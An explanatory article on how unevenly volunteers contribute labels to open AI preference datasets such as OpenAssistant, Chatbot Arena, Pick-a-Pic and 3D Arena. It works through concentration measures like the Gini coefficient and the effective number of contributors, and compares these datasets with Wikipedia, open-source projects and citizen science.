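# Uneven participation and heavy contributors in volunteer preference datasets

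## What is a volunteer preference dataset, and how is uneven contribution measured?

A preference dataset is a collection of human judgements that compare the outputs of AI systems. A person reads two answers to the same question, or looks at two images generated from the same description, and records which one is better. Each recorded judgement is a label. Developers use labels to rank AI systems and to train a reward model, which learns to score outputs roughly as the labellers would. They then use its scores to train a chatbot or an image generator.

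Preference labels are expensive to collect. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) cites an estimate that Meta spent about 8 million dollars on the preference data for its Llama 2 models, which outsiders cannot get. Volunteer projects avoid this cost by opening a website where anyone can judge outputs without pay, then publishing the data they collect. Because nobody assigns the work, one visitor may leave four labels and never return while another leaves several hundred, and the published dataset includes both.

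A contributor is a person who supplies labels, or the account, address or code that represents that person in the data. Heavy contributors, whom some researchers call "power users", are the small group who supply far more labels than the typical contributor. Whether they distort a model depends first on their share of the data, which is harder to measure than it sounds.

### Three volunteer projects

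OpenAssistant began in January 2023 as an attempt to build an open alternative to ChatGPT. According to Hahn, in *OpenAssistant*, the open-source AI association LAION backed it, together with Andreas Köpf and Yannic Kilcher. Volunteers wrote questions, wrote replies in the role of the assistant, rated messages for quality and spam, and ranked competing replies from best to worst. Most of the replies they ranked were written by other volunteers, whereas reward models normally learn from judgements of machine output. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 13,500 volunteers, 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. The volunteers were unpaid but earned points and places on a leaderboard, and the dataset was made public at the end. According to Willison, in *OpenAssistant is Completed*, Kilcher announced in October 2023 that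 the project was closing because it could no longer justify the overhead of infrastructure and moderation.

Researchers at Berkeley, Stanford and San Diego, working under the name LMSYS, opened Chatbot Arena in April 2023. A visitor types any question, receives answers from two unnamed chatbots, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the names only after the vote. In return, visitors use the chatbots for free. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported more than fifty chatbots and about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users. The votes feed a public leaderboard, and Arena discloses in *How It Works* that it shares some visitor feedback with the firms that build the models. The project has since become a company, and LMArena (2026) claimed more than five million monthly users when it announced a $150 million funding round.

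*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected volunteer preferences about images, as the other two datasets did for text. Researchers at Tel Aviv University and the company Stability AI built a web app in which a user writes a description, sees two generated images and picks the better one or declares a tie. The app then replaces the losing image with a new one, and this repeats until the user changes the description. In return, users got the images. The researchers recruited users through social media, asked for a Gmail or Discord login, and had gathered 968,965 judgements from 6,394 users by the time of writing. They trained a reward model called PickScore on an earlier, filtered version with 583,747 training examples from 4,375 users.

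### From labels to a reward model

The step from labels to scores rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give output A the score s(A) and output B the score s(B). The Bradley–Terry model puts the chance that a person prefers A at

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A)))

The chance depends only on the difference between the scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% with a lead of one point, and 88% with a lead of two.

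Chiang and colleagues use the formula to rank chatbots, so each chatbot has one score, and the fitted scores make up the leaderboard. A reward model needs a score for every single output, including outputs that nobody has judged. A neural network therefore computes the score from the prompt and the output together. To train it, developers define a loss, a number that grows when the network's scores disagree with the labels. For one label, where a contributor saw prompt x and preferred output w to output l, the loss is

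loss = −log σ( r(x, w) − r(x, l) )

Here r(x, w) and r(x, l) are the scores that the network gives the preferred and rejected outputs. The function σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) is the Bradley–Terry formula again. It turns the preferred output's lead, d = r(x, w) − r(x, l), into the probability that the network assigns to the contributor's choice. The negative logarithm makes the loss small when this probability is high and large when it is low. The loss is 0.31 if the preferred output leads by one point and 1.31 if it trails by one point. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss over all labels.

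When a volunteer ranks several replies at once, as in OpenAssistant, the ranking splits into pairs. Four replies give six pairs, and Kilcher and colleagues divide the total loss by the number of pairs. PickScore uses the same pairwise loss when a volunteer clearly prefers one image. For a tie, Kirstain and colleagues set the target probability to one half for each image, which moves the two scores closer together.

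The loss includes the prompt and each output but doesn't identify the contributor. This is pooled training, in which every label counts the same, so someone who gave 280 labels accounts for 280 terms in the sum, while someone who gave four accounts for four. How much this imbalance affects the learned preferences depends on how much people's tastes differ.

Weights would be easy to add, and these projects already use some. Kirstain and colleagues weight each example in inverse proportion to how often its prompt occurs, so that a few much-judged prompts do not dominate. Chiang and colleagues divide each vote by the probability that the site would show that pair of chatbots, because the site shows some pairs more often than others. Neither correction depends on who made the judgment. The prompt weighting does incidentally limit the influence of one kind of heavy contributor. If a user judges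 a hundred images for one prompt, those judgments together get the weight of a single prompt, but a user who writes a hundred prompts keeps the weight of all hundred.

OpenAssistant combines individual preferences even earlier, before the reward model is trained. In the settings that Kilcher and colleagues list, the platform collects three rankings of each set of replies and merges them into one consensus order using a voting rule known as ranked pairs. Suppose two volunteers rank three replies A, B, C and the third ranks them B, A, C. All three put C last and two put A above B, so the merged order is A, B, C, and the third volunteer's preference for B over A is lost. Merging limits one person's influence on any one set of replies, but not how many sets that person can rank.

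### Measuring concentration

This example uses an invented dataset of 10,000 labels from 1,000 contributors, with round numbers to make the arithmetic easy to check.

| Group | People | Labels each | Labels in total | Share of people | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 10 | 280 | 2,800 | 1% | 28% |
| Regular | 90 | 40 | 3,600 | 9% | 36% |
| Occasional | 900 | 4 | 3,600 | 90% | 36% |

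The simplest measure is the top share, the fraction of all labels that the most active 1% or 10% of contributors supply. The top 1% are the ten heavy contributors, who supply 2,800 of the 10,000 labels, or 28%. The top 10% also includes the ninety regulars, which brings the total to 2,800 + 3,600 = 6,400 labels, or 64%. Top shares are easy to understand, but they don't show how labels are distributed within the top group.

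Another check compares the mean with the median. The mean is 10,000 / 1,000 = 10 labels per person, though nobody in the example gave exactly ten. The median is the count for the person in the middle when everyone is ranked by number of labels. Here it is 4, because the middle falls well inside the 900 occasional contributors. The mean is two and a half times the median, which is a sign that a few people pull the average up. Projects often publish only totals. Dividing them gives about 152 judgements per user for Pick-a-Pic and fewer than three votes per user for Chatbot Arena, but neither figure shows how evenly the contributions are spread.

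The Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes, sums up the whole distribution in one number. Line the contributors up from least to most active and plot the running share of labels against the running share of people. If everyone gave the same number, the plot would be a straight diagonal. The more unequal the counts, the deeper the curve sags below it. The coefficient is one minus twice the area under the curve: 0 for perfect equality, close to 1 when one person in a large crowd supplies everything. In the example the curve runs through three corners. The first 90% of people hold 36% of the labels, the first 99% hold 72%, and all of them hold 100%. The area splits into three strips:

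- occasional contributors: 0.90 × (0 + 0.36) / 2 = 0.1620
- regular contributors: 0.09 × (0.36 + 0.72) / 2 = 0.0486
- heavy contributors: 0.01 × (0.72 + 1) / 2 = 0.0086

The strips add up to 0.2192, and 1 − 2 × 0.2192 ≈ 0.56. Two contributors picked at random differ by 11.2 labels on average, and dividing that difference by 20, twice the mean, also gives 0.56.

The effective number of contributors asks how many equally active people would give a dataset just as concentrated. It is the square of the total label count divided by the sum of the squared individual counts:

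- heavy: 10 × 280² = 784,000
- regular: 90 × 40² = 144,000
- occasional: 900 × 4² = 14,400

The squares of the individual label counts sum to 942,400, and 10,000² / 942,400 is about 106. By this measure, the thousand people are equivalent to 106 people who contributed equally. The result would be 1,000 if each person had given ten labels and 1 if one person had given them all. In two random draws, with the first label put back before the second draw, the probability that the same person supplied both labels is about 1 in 106, compared with 1 in 1,000 if everyone had contributed equally. The ten heavy contributors account for 83% of the sum of squares, so this measure depends mostly on them.

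These measures can respond very differently to the same change. Suppose one of the ten heavy contributors gives 2,440 labels and the other nine give 40 each. The ten still supply 2,800, so both top shares stay the same, and the Gini coefficient barely moves (it still rounds to 0.56). But the effective number drops from 106 to 16. That drop matters most to someone worried that one person's taste could shape the dataset, and the top 1% share alone would not show it.

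The Gini coefficient can mislead in the opposite direction. If 1,000 new visitors leave one label each, the coefficient rises from 0.56 to 0.66 because there are more people with very few labels. But the effective number also rises, from 106 to 128, because the heavy contributors now account for a smaller share of the labels. A site that attracts many one-time visitors will therefore tend to have a high Gini coefficient whether or not the dataset depends heavily on its most active users. The effective number is probably the most useful single figure for judging dependence on a few people, and the top share can be added for readers who want something easier to picture.

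More labels do not always make a dataset broader. According to Arena's *FAQ*, "The more you vote, the more reliable and representative the leaderboard becomes". Repeated votes may improve reliability by averaging out a person's slips. But if one of the ten heavy contributors in the example doubles their output to 560 labels, the total grows while the effective number falls from 106 to 90.

### Users, labels and identifiers

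The share of users who hold a preference can be very different from the share of labels they supply. Suppose fifty of the contributors in the example, or 5%, prefer long answers to short ones. If all fifty are occasional contributors, they supply 200 labels, or 2% of the data. If they are the ten heavy contributors and forty of the regulars, they supply 2,800 + 1,600 = 4,400 labels, or 44%.

The same caution applies to demographic figures. Kilcher and colleagues surveyed OpenAssistant's contributors through the project's Discord server and received 270 answers, about 2% of the volunteers. They report that 89.1% of annotators identify as male and that the median age is 26, but these figures describe only the people who answered. The researchers expected active contributors to be more likely to respond, so the survey may reflect who produced the labels better than it reflects the whole membership,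 but measuring the difference would require each respondent's label count.

Even the count of users is unreliable, because most projects count a proxy for people, such as internet addresses or accounts. Internet addresses are a poor proxy. People in one office or student residence may share an address, and one person may vote from home, from work and from a phone, or get a new address from the provider every few days. Accounts are a better proxy, but a person can open a second one in minutes.

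The two kinds of error push the measures in opposite directions. If each of the ten heavy contributors in the example splits their votes evenly between two addresses, the dataset contains twenty addresses with 140 labels each, and the effective number appears to be 182 instead of 106. If instead 100 occasional contributors share one address, that address has 400 labels and appears to be the heaviest contributor, and the effective number appears to be 91. An analyst cannot tell from the identifiers alone which error has occurred.

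Chatbot Arena's documents sometimes count users and sometimes count IP addresses. In July 2023, LMSYS reported around 53,000 votes from 19,000 unique IP addresses. For the 33,000 conversations published with that announcement, the version of the post on Arena's site reports "over 13K users", while the data card for LMSYS's *chatbot_arena_conversations* gives the source as 13,000 unique IP addresses. Chiang and colleagues report 90,000 users, but their test for suspicious voters treats each IP address as one user. Pick-a-Pic's login makes its user counts more reliable, and Kirstain and colleagues banned people who ran several copies of the app at once, which at least discouraged the crudest way for one person to appear as several users.

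The data a project publishes also determine what outsiders can measure. The 2023 Chatbot Arena release attaches an anonymised user ID to every vote, so anyone can count votes per ID. LMArena (2025) lists a session ID but no user ID among the main fields of a later release of 140,000 votes. A session is one continuous conversation, which LMArena assumes generally comes from one person. The longest session had 118 votes, and about 70% of votes were the first in their session. Someone who returns every evening looks like a new contributor each time, so session counts give only a lower bound on how much the heaviest voters contributed.

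OpenAssistant's data card lists a user ID for the author of each message, but for ratings it gives only a combined value and a count, such as a quality of 0.416 from three raters. Anyone can therefore work out how many messages each volunteer wrote, but not how many ratings each volunteer gave.

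## Why do a few volunteers do most of the work?

Volunteer projects had heavy contributors long before anyone collected preferences about AI outputs. Researchers have counted the work of encyclopedia editors, programmers, amateur astronomers and voters on a question-and-answer site, and found that in each group a few people did most of the work. The cause is harder to establish, partly because several explanations predict similar counts.

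### Shares in earlier projects

The best-known summary of uneven participation is the 1% rule, a term that the bloggers Ben McConnell and Jackie Huba coined in 2006. In its longer version, 1% of a site's users create content, 9% edit it and 90% only read. This rule of thumb describes a site's whole audience and does not show how much of the work the 1% do. A preference dataset includes only people who gave at least one label, so it is more useful to compare it with how contributors to earlier projects divided the work.

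Wikipedia has the longest record. Its founder, Jimmy Wales, reported that 2.5% of registered users had made half of all edits as of December 2004. According to a footnote at the publisher InformIT, a 2009 paper by Bongwon Suh and colleagues found that the top 1% of editors made 55% of edits. In *Power of the Few vs. Wisdom of the Crowd*, Kittur, Chi and colleagues analysed the English edition's history up to July 2006, more than 58 million revisions. In their data, 967 administrators averaged 12,280 edits each, or about 11.9 million in all, a fifth of the total. Administrators are experienced editors whom their peers have chosen for extra powers, such as temporarily blocking changes to a page.

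Ortega Soto's doctoral thesis, *Wikipedia* (2009), counted revisions per registered author in the ten largest language editions. The Gini coefficient ranged from 0.93 to 0.96, and in each edition fewer than 10% of authors had made more than 90% of the revisions. The counts followed a power law, which means that multiplying a threshold by a given number always shrinks the share of people above it by the same factor. On the curve fitted to the English edition, about half of the authors with at least ten revisions have at least forty, and about half of those have at least 160. The halving continues until the counts near the limit of what one person can do, so no natural line separates heavy contributors from ordinary ones. *Wisdom of the Crowd or Wisdom of a Few?* (Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper, 2015) describes a power law as the known pattern of user activity in most settings.

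In *A Case Study of Open Source Software Development*, Mockus, Fielding and Herbsleb counted changes to the code of the Apache web server, an open-source program that volunteers built alongside other jobs. The 15 most active of its 388 contributors, or 4%, made over 83% of the changes. They handled only 66% of problem reports, perhaps because fixing a fault takes less knowledge of the whole program than adding a feature does.

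In *Two case studies of open source software development* (2002), the same researchers added Mozilla and proposed a general rule that a core group would write at least 80% of new functions, and would have no more than 10 to 15 members if it coordinated only informally. Mozilla is a poor guide to volunteers, because Netscape managed it and paid some developers to work on it full time. In *The FreeBSD Project*, Dinh-Trong and Bieman tested the rule on an open-source operating system, using its code archive from 1993 to 2003. FreeBSD needed a larger group than Apache to produce 80% of the system, so the size of the core seems to vary with the project.

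Citizen science is closer to labelling, because its volunteers make many small, separate judgements. In *Crowd science user contribution patterns and their implications*, Sauermann and Franzoni studied seven projects that opened in 2010 on Zooniverse, a website where volunteers classify images of galaxies or transcribe old ships' logs. They counted the classifications that 100,386 participants made in the first 180 days of each project, counting anyone who joined two projects twice. The top 10% of participants in each project made between 71% and 88% of its classifications, 79% on average, and the Gini coefficient averaged 0.85. The invented dataset of 10,000 labels is less concentrated than any of the seven projects, with 64% of its labels from the top 10% and a Gini coefficient of 0.56.

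Votes on Quora, a site where users answer each other's questions and vote for good answers, are closer still. In *Who Is Authoritative?*, Paul, Hong and Chi (2012) followed 3,917 users for 23 days in 2011. Of these, 71.4% voted at least once, casting 49,327 votes in total. The median voter cast 7 votes and the mean was 17.6, two and a half times as many, the same ratio as in the invented dataset. The 71.4% voting rate is far from the 1% rule, but the sample included only people who had recently answered a question, which excluded silent readers.

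### Time, interest and skill

Volunteers may arrive with different amounts of free time and interest. The title of Panciera, Halfaker and Terveen's 2009 study of Wikipedia's power editors, *Wikipedians Are Born, Not Made*, states the strongest form of this view. *Trade-offs in motivating volunteer effort* (2019), a field experiment on the largest crowd science platform, found significant differences among contributors in both motivation and ability.

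Nearly all of the gap in output comes from hours worked rather than speed. If 10% of people supply 79% of the classifications, the average member of that group does about 34 times as much as the average person outside it. The top 10% worked faster in six of the seven Zooniverse projects, but they took only about 14% less time per classification, enough for 16% more output in an hour. They typically had no speed advantage on their first day, so they seem to have gained it through practice.

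Researchers don't yet know why some volunteers give so many more hours than others. Sauermann and Franzoni had no background information on the users, and the date someone joined did not consistently predict whether they would return. *Participation dynamics in crowd based knowledge production* separates how strong a person's interest is at one moment from how long it lasts, but total counts combine the two. Someone who classifies galaxies for three hours and never comes back can have the same count as someone who classifies for ten minutes on eighteen evenings. In most of the Zooniverse projects, people who returned on several days supplied most of the work, even when they did little on each day.

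### Leaving after one visit

On average, 73% of Zooniverse participants contributed on only one day. Sauermann and Franzoni calculate that the 27% who returned supplied 85% of the classifications.

Dropout alone is not enough to explain why a few volunteers do most of the work. Suppose every volunteer has the same 27% chance of returning after each visit and does the same amount of work each time. Then 27% make a second visit, 0.27² = 7.3% make a third, and so on. The Gini coefficient for this pattern is q / (1 + q), where q is the chance of returning, so it stays below 0.5 even if almost everyone comes back after each visit.

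| Measure | If everyone had the same 27% chance | Zooniverse |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work from one-time visitors | 53% | 15% |
| Share of work from the top 10% | 22% | 79% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| People active on at least seven days | 0.04% | 4.13% |

The 27% is an average over seven projects, and the 180-day cutoff hides some later returns, but neither could plausibly explain gaps this large. People who have come back once must be much more likely to come back again. If 27% of people contribute on a second day and about 4% on a seventh, the chance of each further return must average about 69%, since 0.27 × 0.69⁵ is about 0.042.

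At least two explanations fit the same return rates. One is that people don't change: 39% of arrivals have a 69% chance of returning after every visit, and the other 61% never return. The other is that everyone arrives with a 27% chance of a second visit, and that visit raises the chance of returning again to 69% because the person has learned the task or formed a habit. Both explanations give the same numbers for the second and seventh days, so we can't tell from activity counts like these whether heavy contributors were different when they arrived or became so by taking part. Finding out would take information about people before they join, or an experiment that changes their first visits.

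If heavy contributors are a fixed type of person, a project that wants broader data has to recruit more people. If early experience turns people into heavy contributors, the project could also try to bring first-time visitors back.

### Recognition and momentum

An active volunteer can also attract attention, enjoy it and do more, which attracts more attention. Network researchers use the term preferential attachment for the general process in which whoever already has a lot tends to gain more.

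Ortega Soto inferred such a process for Wikipedia from the power law in its revision counts, but acknowledged that several processes can produce a power law. He relied on earlier work about links between articles, so his argument supports the idea that popular pages attract editors at least as well as the idea that busy editors become busier.

Interviews give more direct evidence. Paul and colleagues talked to ten Quora users, some of whom said that votes for their answers made them feel rewarded and that they took part partly to build a reputation. Votes were spread very unevenly, as the median answerer received one and the mean was 5.1. But the researchers chose interviewees with moderate to high activity, so they heard from nobody who had been ignored and left. The votes also rewarded people for writing answers rather than for voting, so the motives for voting remain largely unexplained.

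The most active volunteers tend to slow down or leave. If momentum were the main reason for their lead, they should pull further ahead and stay there. Among Zooniverse users with at least seven active days, the average gap between visits grew from 5.2 days after the first visit to 8.3 days after the sixth. On Wikipedia, Ortega Soto defined the core as the most active 10% of authors in each month, and more than half of those who entered it left in under 100 days. In the English and Portuguese editions, more than half left in under 30 days.

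Newcomers replaced the earlier heavy contributors, so the work remained concentrated while the people changed. In *Wikipedia's 1%*, Bush reports a similar conclusion from the Purdue researchers Sorin Matei and Brian Britt, who describe "a stable power hierarchy with individual mobility". A preference dataset collected over a few weeks could therefore reflect a handful of enthusiasts when they were most active, and a second round a few months later could reflect a different handful.

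Recognition may still delay departure. Ortega Soto found that authors stayed longer if they had joined discussions about articles or worked on "featured" articles, which the community had judged best. He treats this participation as a cause of staying, but it could equally be a sign of commitment, since someone who plans to stay has more reason to join the discussions.

### Points and leaderboards

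Some projects deliberately reward volume. OpenAssistant's original plan included "a leaderboard to motivate the community" that would show the most active users, and gifts for the top contributors. On the site, volunteers rose through levels as they earned points, and leaderboards covered periods from the current day to all time. Points depended partly on how other users rated a volunteer's contributions, not just on how many they made.

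All-time leaderboards favour volunteers who joined early. If the leader earns 50 points a day, an equally active volunteer who joins 30 days later stays 1,500 points behind for as long as both continue. A daily leaderboard starts everyone at zero, so a newcomer can reach the top by evening, but only by doing a great deal of work. Daily leaderboards probably spread the reward over more people, but they still reward quantity.

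Awarding points based on other people's ratings discourages careless work, but it also gives volunteers a reason to write what the raters like. If a few people do much of the rating, their preferences affect who earns points and, in turn, what others write. How much this happened in OpenAssistant is unknown, because the points and leaderboards were open to everyone and there is no group without them for comparison.

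Other projects show that concentration doesn't require a scoring system. Zooniverse relied mainly on people's interest in the subject, and its top 10% still did 79% of the work. Quora had no points system either. Sauermann and Franzoni also cite three projects built as games: Citizen Sort, Foldit and Phylo. Most Citizen Sort players soon lost interest, and a small number accounted for a disproportionate share of the playing time. In Foldit and Phylo, a very small number of players produced most of the improvements in score. The researchers expected game incentives to change the exact dropout rates and Gini coefficients, but not the general pattern.

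Project design can change how much volunteers do. In *Trade-offs in motivating volunteer effort*, the researchers gave some volunteers clearer information about either the result the scientists wanted or the labour the task required. Each kind of information significantly reduced the quantity of contributions and raised their quality. The fall in total output could have come from heavy or occasional contributors, so the work could have become either more or less concentrated among a few people.

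### Does concentration fall as a project grows?

Studies of Wikipedia seem to disagree. Kittur and colleagues found that administrators made 59% of each month's edits at their peak in late 2002 and only 10% by mid-2006. Administrators' monthly edits rose for most of that time, but the number of people with fewer than 100 edits grew much faster. On del.icio.us, a bookmark-sharing site, the share of the most active class of users fell from 78% to 27% by June 2006, and the share of the least active class rose from 3% to 31%.

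The fall in administrators' share of the work looks smaller when measured in words. Kittur and colleagues counted the words that each edit added or removed, and by that measure the administrators' share held at about 30% during 2005 while their share of edits fell from about 30% to 10%. The data for the final months also exaggerate the decline, because people who joined in early 2006 had not yet had time to become administrators. The researchers acknowledged this lag, but it cannot explain a fall that began in 2004.

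Ortega Soto found no such decline. In all ten editions, the Gini coefficient for a single month stayed between 0.80 and 0.85 after the first two years. Coefficients for the whole history, if anything, rose slowly.

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Suppose the invented dataset grows tenfold with the same mix of people, so that it has 100 heavy contributors, 900 regulars and 9,000 occasional ones. The original ten heavy contributors now supply 2.8% of the labels instead of 28%, but the top 1% still supply 28%, and the Gini coefficient is still 0.56. Tracking the original group therefore suggests that the work has shifted to the crowd, while measuring inequality shows no change. The growth does make it less likely that a few people's tastes dominate, because the effective number of contributors rises from 106 to about 1,060.

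This does not fully resolve the conflict, since Kittur and colleagues found that the mix itself had shifted towards people who edited little. But an influx of such people can lower the heavy contributors' share while raising the Gini coefficient, as the thousand one-time visitors did in the invented dataset. Ortega Soto also left out anonymous editors, whom he could not track individually.

A preference dataset can also look more unequal simply because its project ran for longer. If a site has ten regulars who each give ten labels a month, and 90 new visitors a month who each give one label and leave, then in any one month the regulars are 10% of the contributors and supply 53% of the labels, for a Gini coefficient of 0.43. Over a year they still supply 53%, but they are now ten people out of 1,090, so the coefficient rises to 0.52 even though nobody has behaved differently. This may partly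 explain why Wikipedia's whole-history figures exceed those from 180 days of Zooniverse.

It is also unclear how far findings from Wikipedia apply to smaller projects. *Participation inequality in wikis* (2018) notes that earlier research focused on large, successful communities and neglected small and medium-sized ones. By 2008 the English Wikipedia had almost 1.5 million registered authors, roughly a hundred times the number of OpenAssistant volunteers.

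## How concentrated are the open preference datasets?

Creators of preference datasets seldom publish how many labels their most active contributors gave. The table covers the three volunteer projects introduced earlier, 3D Arena (a site where visitors compare computer-generated 3D objects), and a dataset for which the AI company Anthropic paid its labellers. The means were calculated by simple division, and the last column shows how much the most active contributors supplied, where this can be determined from the figures.

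| Dataset | Labels | Contributors | Mean each | Most active group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, 2023 | 461,292 ratings | over 13,500 volunteers | 34 | "significant proportion" |
| Pick-a-Pic, 2023 | 968,965 judgements | 6,394 accounts | 152 | – |
| Chatbot Arena, April to June 2023 | 33,000 votes | 13,000 addresses | 2.5 | 0.3% gave 13% |
| Chatbot Arena, to January 2024 | 243,329 votes | 90,051 users | 2.7 | – |
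| Chatbot Arena, to August 2024 | 1,795,852 votes | 491,867 identifiers | 3.7 | 1% gave about 22% |
| 3D Arena, to May 2025 | 123,243 votes | 8,096 accounts | 15.2 | 3.7% gave 12% to 66% |
| Anthropic, 2022 (paid) | 338,704 conversations | 143 workers | 2,369 | – |

### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena has the best figures, because LMSYS released voter identifiers for part of its history. According to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), anyone could vote without registering, so LMSYS had to identify voters by internet address rather than by account.

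The mean number of votes per address stayed low while the number of votes grew more than thirtyfold. The mean was 2.8 in LMSYS's first published count, in July 2023, 2.7 in January 2024 and 3.7 in August 2024. A small share of users could still have cast many of the votes. If 900 of the 90,051 users in the January 2024 count had cast 100 votes each, they would have supplied 37% of the total, and the mean would still have been 2.7.

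Two groups of researchers have since published figures that show part of the tail. In *am-ELO*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used the 33,000 conversations that LMSYS released in 2023. They needed many votes per person to estimate how closely each voter's choices followed the overall ranking of chatbots, so they removed every address with fewer than 50 votes. This left 42 of the roughly 13,000 addresses (0.3%), which had cast 4,321 votes (13%), an average of 103 each. The other addresses averaged 2.2.

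If Liu and colleagues removed nothing else, these counts also limit the share of votes that could have come from the top 1% of addresses. The top 1% would be 130 addresses, the 42 and the next 88, and none of those 88 cast more than 49 votes. The top 1% supplied about 14% of the votes if the 88 were no more active than the average remaining address, and 26% if they all cast 49 votes.

The effective number of contributors would be highest, at about 2,100, if votes were spread evenly among the 42 heavy addresses and evenly among the rest. It would be lowest, at about 180, if one address cast 2,271 votes, the other 41 heavy addresses cast 50 each, and the remaining votes were concentrated as tightly as the limit of 49 votes per address allows. The true figure is probably much nearer the upper limit, since the lower one requires one address to have cast more than half of the heavy voters' votes.

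The second set of figures covers a much larger log, which LMSYS released so that outsiders could reproduce its leaderboard. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, used the log to study whether people judge an unchanged chatbot more harshly over time. They therefore focused on 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 in which both chatbots were fixed versions. The most active 1% of identifiers accounted for 22% of these votes.

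Without the top 1%, 985,578 votes remain in the study, so that group cast about 275,000. If the 1% is taken from the 398,059 identifiers that voted on these pairs, it contains about 3,980 identifiers that averaged 69 votes each, while the other 99% averaged 2.5. The effective number of contributors is then at most about 74,000, and lower if votes were uneven within either group.

Repeat voters cast a larger share of the votes than the low mean suggests. Only 344,524 of the votes on fixed pairs (27%) were an identifier's first. The 6% of identifiers active over at least a month accounted for 29% of the votes, about 15 each.

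Arena's voting, at 22%, looks less concentrated than Wikipedia's editing, where the top 1% of editors made 55% of edits. Some of the difference may come from Arena's voter identifiers, which LMSYS derived from internet addresses. The true share for individual people is higher than 22% if regular voters often changed address, and lower if several people shared one.

Chen and colleagues reported the 22% figure while checking whether a few enthusiasts accounted for their main result. For the same pair of fixed chatbots, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month with everyone included and by 1.65 points without the most active 1%. Heavy voters can supply a fifth of the data and barely change a result if their votes follow the same trend as everyone else's. The check covers only that trend, so heavy voters could still differ from the rest in which answers they prefer.

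### OpenAssistant and Pick-a-Pic

Kilcher and colleagues plot each OpenAssistant volunteer's contributions and report that a small number of "power users" supplied a significant proportion of the dataset, but they don't give a percentage. They list uneven contribution among the dataset's biases because they expect it to over-represent the values and interests of the most engaged volunteers. They base this expectation on the contribution counts without measuring the effect, and they call for research into it.

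The mean number of contributions per OpenAssistant volunteer depends on which tasks are counted. Volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks, or about 46 each. They averaged about 34 quality ratings and about 11 written messages. These tasks differ greatly in effort and in how they affect a model. Rating a message takes seconds, whereas Kilcher and colleagues say that replying as the assistant is labour-intensive and often requires outside research. The same person may rate many messages but write few, so a single figure for the top contributors' share of all contributions would mix several distributions.

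The released author IDs make it possible to count messages per volunteer, but these counts can mislead. Writing opening prompts was so popular that the site used a lottery to decide which ones other volunteers would continue. Of the 161,443 messages, 52,159 (nearly a third) are prompts still waiting in that lottery, with no replies. A volunteer who wrote hundreds of them would look like a heavy contributor, although a prompt without replies gives a reward model nothing to compare. Counting messages only in the 10,968 completed conversations would avoid this problem, but it would still leave out who ranked the replies, and the reward model learns from those rankings.

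The released data may also be more or less concentrated than the activity on the site. Moderators could delete every message from a user, and the export left out deleted messages, so a prolific spammer may be missing from the counts. Kilcher and colleagues also think that some users may have entered data by automated means, despite efforts to keep out copied text. A script could let a user contribute more than their spare time would otherwise allow.

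Pick-a-Pic's mean of 152 judgements per user is more than fifty times Arena's, mostly because the app collects a run of judgements for each prompt. Kirstain and colleagues recorded 66,798 prompts, about ten per user, with 14.5 judgements per prompt. Someone who tries ten ideas in an evening can reach the average. The judgements within a run also overlap, because the winning image stays on the screen and is compared with the next one, so fifteen judgements of one prompt carry less information than fifteen unrelated ones.

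None of this shows how the judgements were spread among the 6,394 users. Kirstain and colleagues limited the number of interactions per user but raised the limit over time, so the limit doesn't establish the largest share one user could have contributed. They kept anonymised user IDs, so in principle one could count each user's judgements.

Kirstain and colleagues did balance the users in the data they held back for testing. They drew 1,000 prompts, each from a different user, split them into a validation set and a test set, and kept one judgement per prompt. In training, every judgement from a heavy contributor counts in full, apart from the adjustment for repeated prompts. PickScore's 70.5% accuracy on the test set therefore measures agreement with 500 equally weighted people. Some of them probably also supplied training data, because Kirstain and colleagues kept prompts, but not users,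 from appearing in both the training and test sets.

### The "super voters" of 3D Arena

One project has published enough detail to test the claim that its voting is not concentrated. *3D Arena* (Ebert, 2025) describes a site on the AI platform Hugging Face where visitors see two 3D objects that different models generated from the same picture and vote for the better one. Voters must log in with a Hugging Face account, so the counts are more reliable than Arena's, which rely on addresses. The median account cast 8 votes and the mean was 15.2.

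Ebert reports that 61.6% of accounts cast 1 to 10 votes, 34.7% cast 11 to 50, and 3.7% cast more than 50. He reads this as broad engagement "rather than concentration among a few 'super voters'", but measuring concentration requires each group's share of the votes, which these percentages don't give. A concentrated dataset would also have a small group of very active accounts, so the 3.7% figure isn't evidence against concentration.

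The published figures set limits on how many votes the 300 or so most active accounts cast. These limits come from working out the fewest votes each group could have cast.

| Votes per account | Accounts | Fewest possible votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 4,987 | 11,567 |
| 11 to 50 | 2,809 | 30,899 |
| More than 50 | 300 | 15,300 |

The last two rows are the products 2,809 × 11 and 300 × 51. The first row also depends on the median. Half of all accounts cast at least 8 votes, so about 940 accounts in the lowest group must have done so, while the other 4,047 could have cast as few as one vote each. That gives 940 × 8 + 4,047 = 11,567.

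The 300 most active accounts therefore cast at least 15,300 of the 123,243 votes, or 12%. The other two groups could easily have cast the rest, for example with about 5 votes per account in the lowest group and 30 in the middle one. If those two groups instead cast as few votes as possible, the top 300 accounts cast the remaining 123,243 − 11,567 − 30,899 = 80,777 votes, which is 66% of the total, or 269 per account.

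Neither extreme is likely. If accounts in the lowest group averaged 5 votes and those in the middle group averaged 20, the top 300 cast 34% of the votes. If the middle group averaged 25 instead, the figure falls to 23%. My guess is somewhere in that region, but it rests on assumed averages and changes a lot with small changes in the middle group's average.

The published median, mean and three percentages would be the same if a single account had cast 53% of the votes, though nothing suggests that one did.

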